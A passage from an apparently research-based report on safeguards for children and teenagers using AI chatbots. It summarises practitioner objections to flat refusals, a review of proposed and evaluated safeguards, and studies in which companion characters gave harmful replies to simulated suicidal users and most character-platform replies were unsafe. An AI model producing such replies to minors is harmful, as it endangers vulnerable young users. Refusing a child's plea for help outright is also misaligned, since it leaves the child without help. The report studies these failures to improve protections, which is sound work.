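The practitioners also objected to flat refusals, because a child who has finally asked for help and gets none may conclude that there is no point in asking anyone. They wanted a chatbot to ask about the situation before giving advice, respond warmly, put the most important point first and direct the child to a person who could help. They also wanted it to be open about being an AI that knows little about the child's life. They considered long replies a problem because a frightened 12-year-old may stop reading after the first paragraph.

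They disagreed about several things:

- One participant thought that telling a child to talk to their mother could be very dangerous in the circumstances, while another endorsed the same advice.
- Some wanted details of local clinics and support groups, but others worried about a chatbot asking children where they live.
- One said that "none of this should be happening in ChatGPT" and preferred a specialised service. Others thought a chatbot was better than nothing for a child with nobody to turn to.

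Each of the 19 people saw two or three cases, so only about three to five people judged each case on average. The study therefore can't show which view is more common among practitioners. It also used single messages to general chatbots, not long conversations with characters.

The objection to refusals applies to children asking for help and doesn't justify letting a character continue a sexual role play with a 13-year-old. A service could block the sexual reply, kindly explain why the scene has stopped and offer help if the child seems upset. *CR4T* (2026) proposes a similar system that rewrites risky replies for adolescents instead of refusing. But a rewritten reply still needs checking, and a character that suddenly talks like a counsellor may put teenagers off.

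### Safeguards that researchers have proposed, built and evaluated

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of children, teenagers and AI published between 2019 and 2026. They recorded how far research had progressed on each safeguard and each risk. Two of the three also worked on YouthSafe.

| Furthest stage reached | Safeguards (of 52) | Risks (of 36) |
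|---|---|---|
| No safeguard identified | | 5 |
| Proposed | 24 | 11 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 |
| Built | 14 | 9 |
| Evaluated | 13 | 10 |

Nearly half the safeguards in the review were only proposals, and researchers had evaluated a quarter of the total. The review is inconsistent about which risks have no safeguard, since its text also lists the reuse of children's data as the only such risk.

Many of the safeguards described here as "evaluated" were tested for accuracy or for whether users completed a task, not for whether young people came to less harm. None of the studies tested a safeguard after users had had time to find ways around it. Many of the systems described as "built" were research prototypes, not products that a company offers to the public.

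Researchers have tested classifiers for young people's private Instagram messages. One trained on conversations with adults posing as minors worked poorly on real teenagers' messages, and training on young people's own data improved the results. Researchers have also tested ways to recognise a crisis when teenagers use slang and exaggeration. Simple definitions of slang helped little. Fuller guidance on context reduced both missed crises and false alarms, but needed much more computing power.

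Researchers have suggested that companion chatbots include natural stopping points, reminders to reflect and encouragement to see friends. Saha and colleagues found that nobody had evaluated these features for long enough to tell whether they reduce attachment or dependence. Better reporting channels and independent oversight of platforms' safety systems were also mostly proposals.

The review covers 52 safeguards for all kinds of AI, including school software and smart speakers. One of its stated limitations is that it underrepresents work by companies. Companies have introduced several safeguards for companion chatbots, such as Character.AI's age model and Meta's alerts to parents, but have published little about how well they work.

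### Filtering messages or reviewing characters before publication

A company can check every message, check each character before publishing it, or do both. Checking messages covers what a character actually writes to each user, so it can catch a popular cartoon hero recommending a gun, which the company would not predict from the character's name and description. But the company has to check billions of messages, each within a second or so, and every false alarm interrupts a conversation.

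A review of the character's card happens once, before any teenager has opened the character and while nobody is waiting for a reply. It suits openly harmful characters, such as those named after school shooters or labelled as sexualised minors. It can also catch an explicit picture, which a message filter would miss.

A character's card is a weaker guide to the conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist) with simulated users in a suicidal crisis. Once a user had begun to plan suicide, at least 70% of conversations with each companion contained five or more harmful elements, so rejecting the bully and approving the therapist would not have solved the problem.

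Chatbots that plainly break a store's rules can still get through its review. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) found that chatbot stores used both automated and human checks, but called the guidelines that FlowGPT and Character.AI gave creators simplistic. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) searched OpenAI's store for "girlfriend" and found several romantic chatbots, which the store's rules banned. OpenAI could have found them with the same simple search, so weak enforcement is a more likely explanation for their presence than difficulty in recognising them.

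A company could also test a character by talking to it before publishing it. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 questions to 16 character platforms and found that 65.1% of replies were unsafe on average. A company could automate a smaller version of this test, with a language model playing a 13-year-old and a classifier flagging unsafe replies. Each conversation would need several turns, because few of the failures in *CompanionSafe* began with the first reply.

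Testing each character in ten conversations of seven replies would take 70 replies, about a tenth of the number of messages that the median Character.AI character had received. That may be too much for hundreds of thousands of new characters a day, most of which almost nobody will use. The company could instead test a new character only after, say, 50 people had used it through direct links, and keep it out of search and recommendations until it passed. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

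Message filtering has better evidence than review of characters before publication, because researchers have measured how often classifiers catch harmful replies and how often they are wrong. Most of the evidence on review consists of harmful characters that got through, which doesn't show how many a careful review would stop. Neither method has good public evidence from teenagers on a live companion platform. A company could collect some by running a classifier on teenagers' chats for a month without blocking anything, and having trained staff read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged messages. It could then publish how many harmful replies the classifier missed and how many harmless ones it would have blocked.
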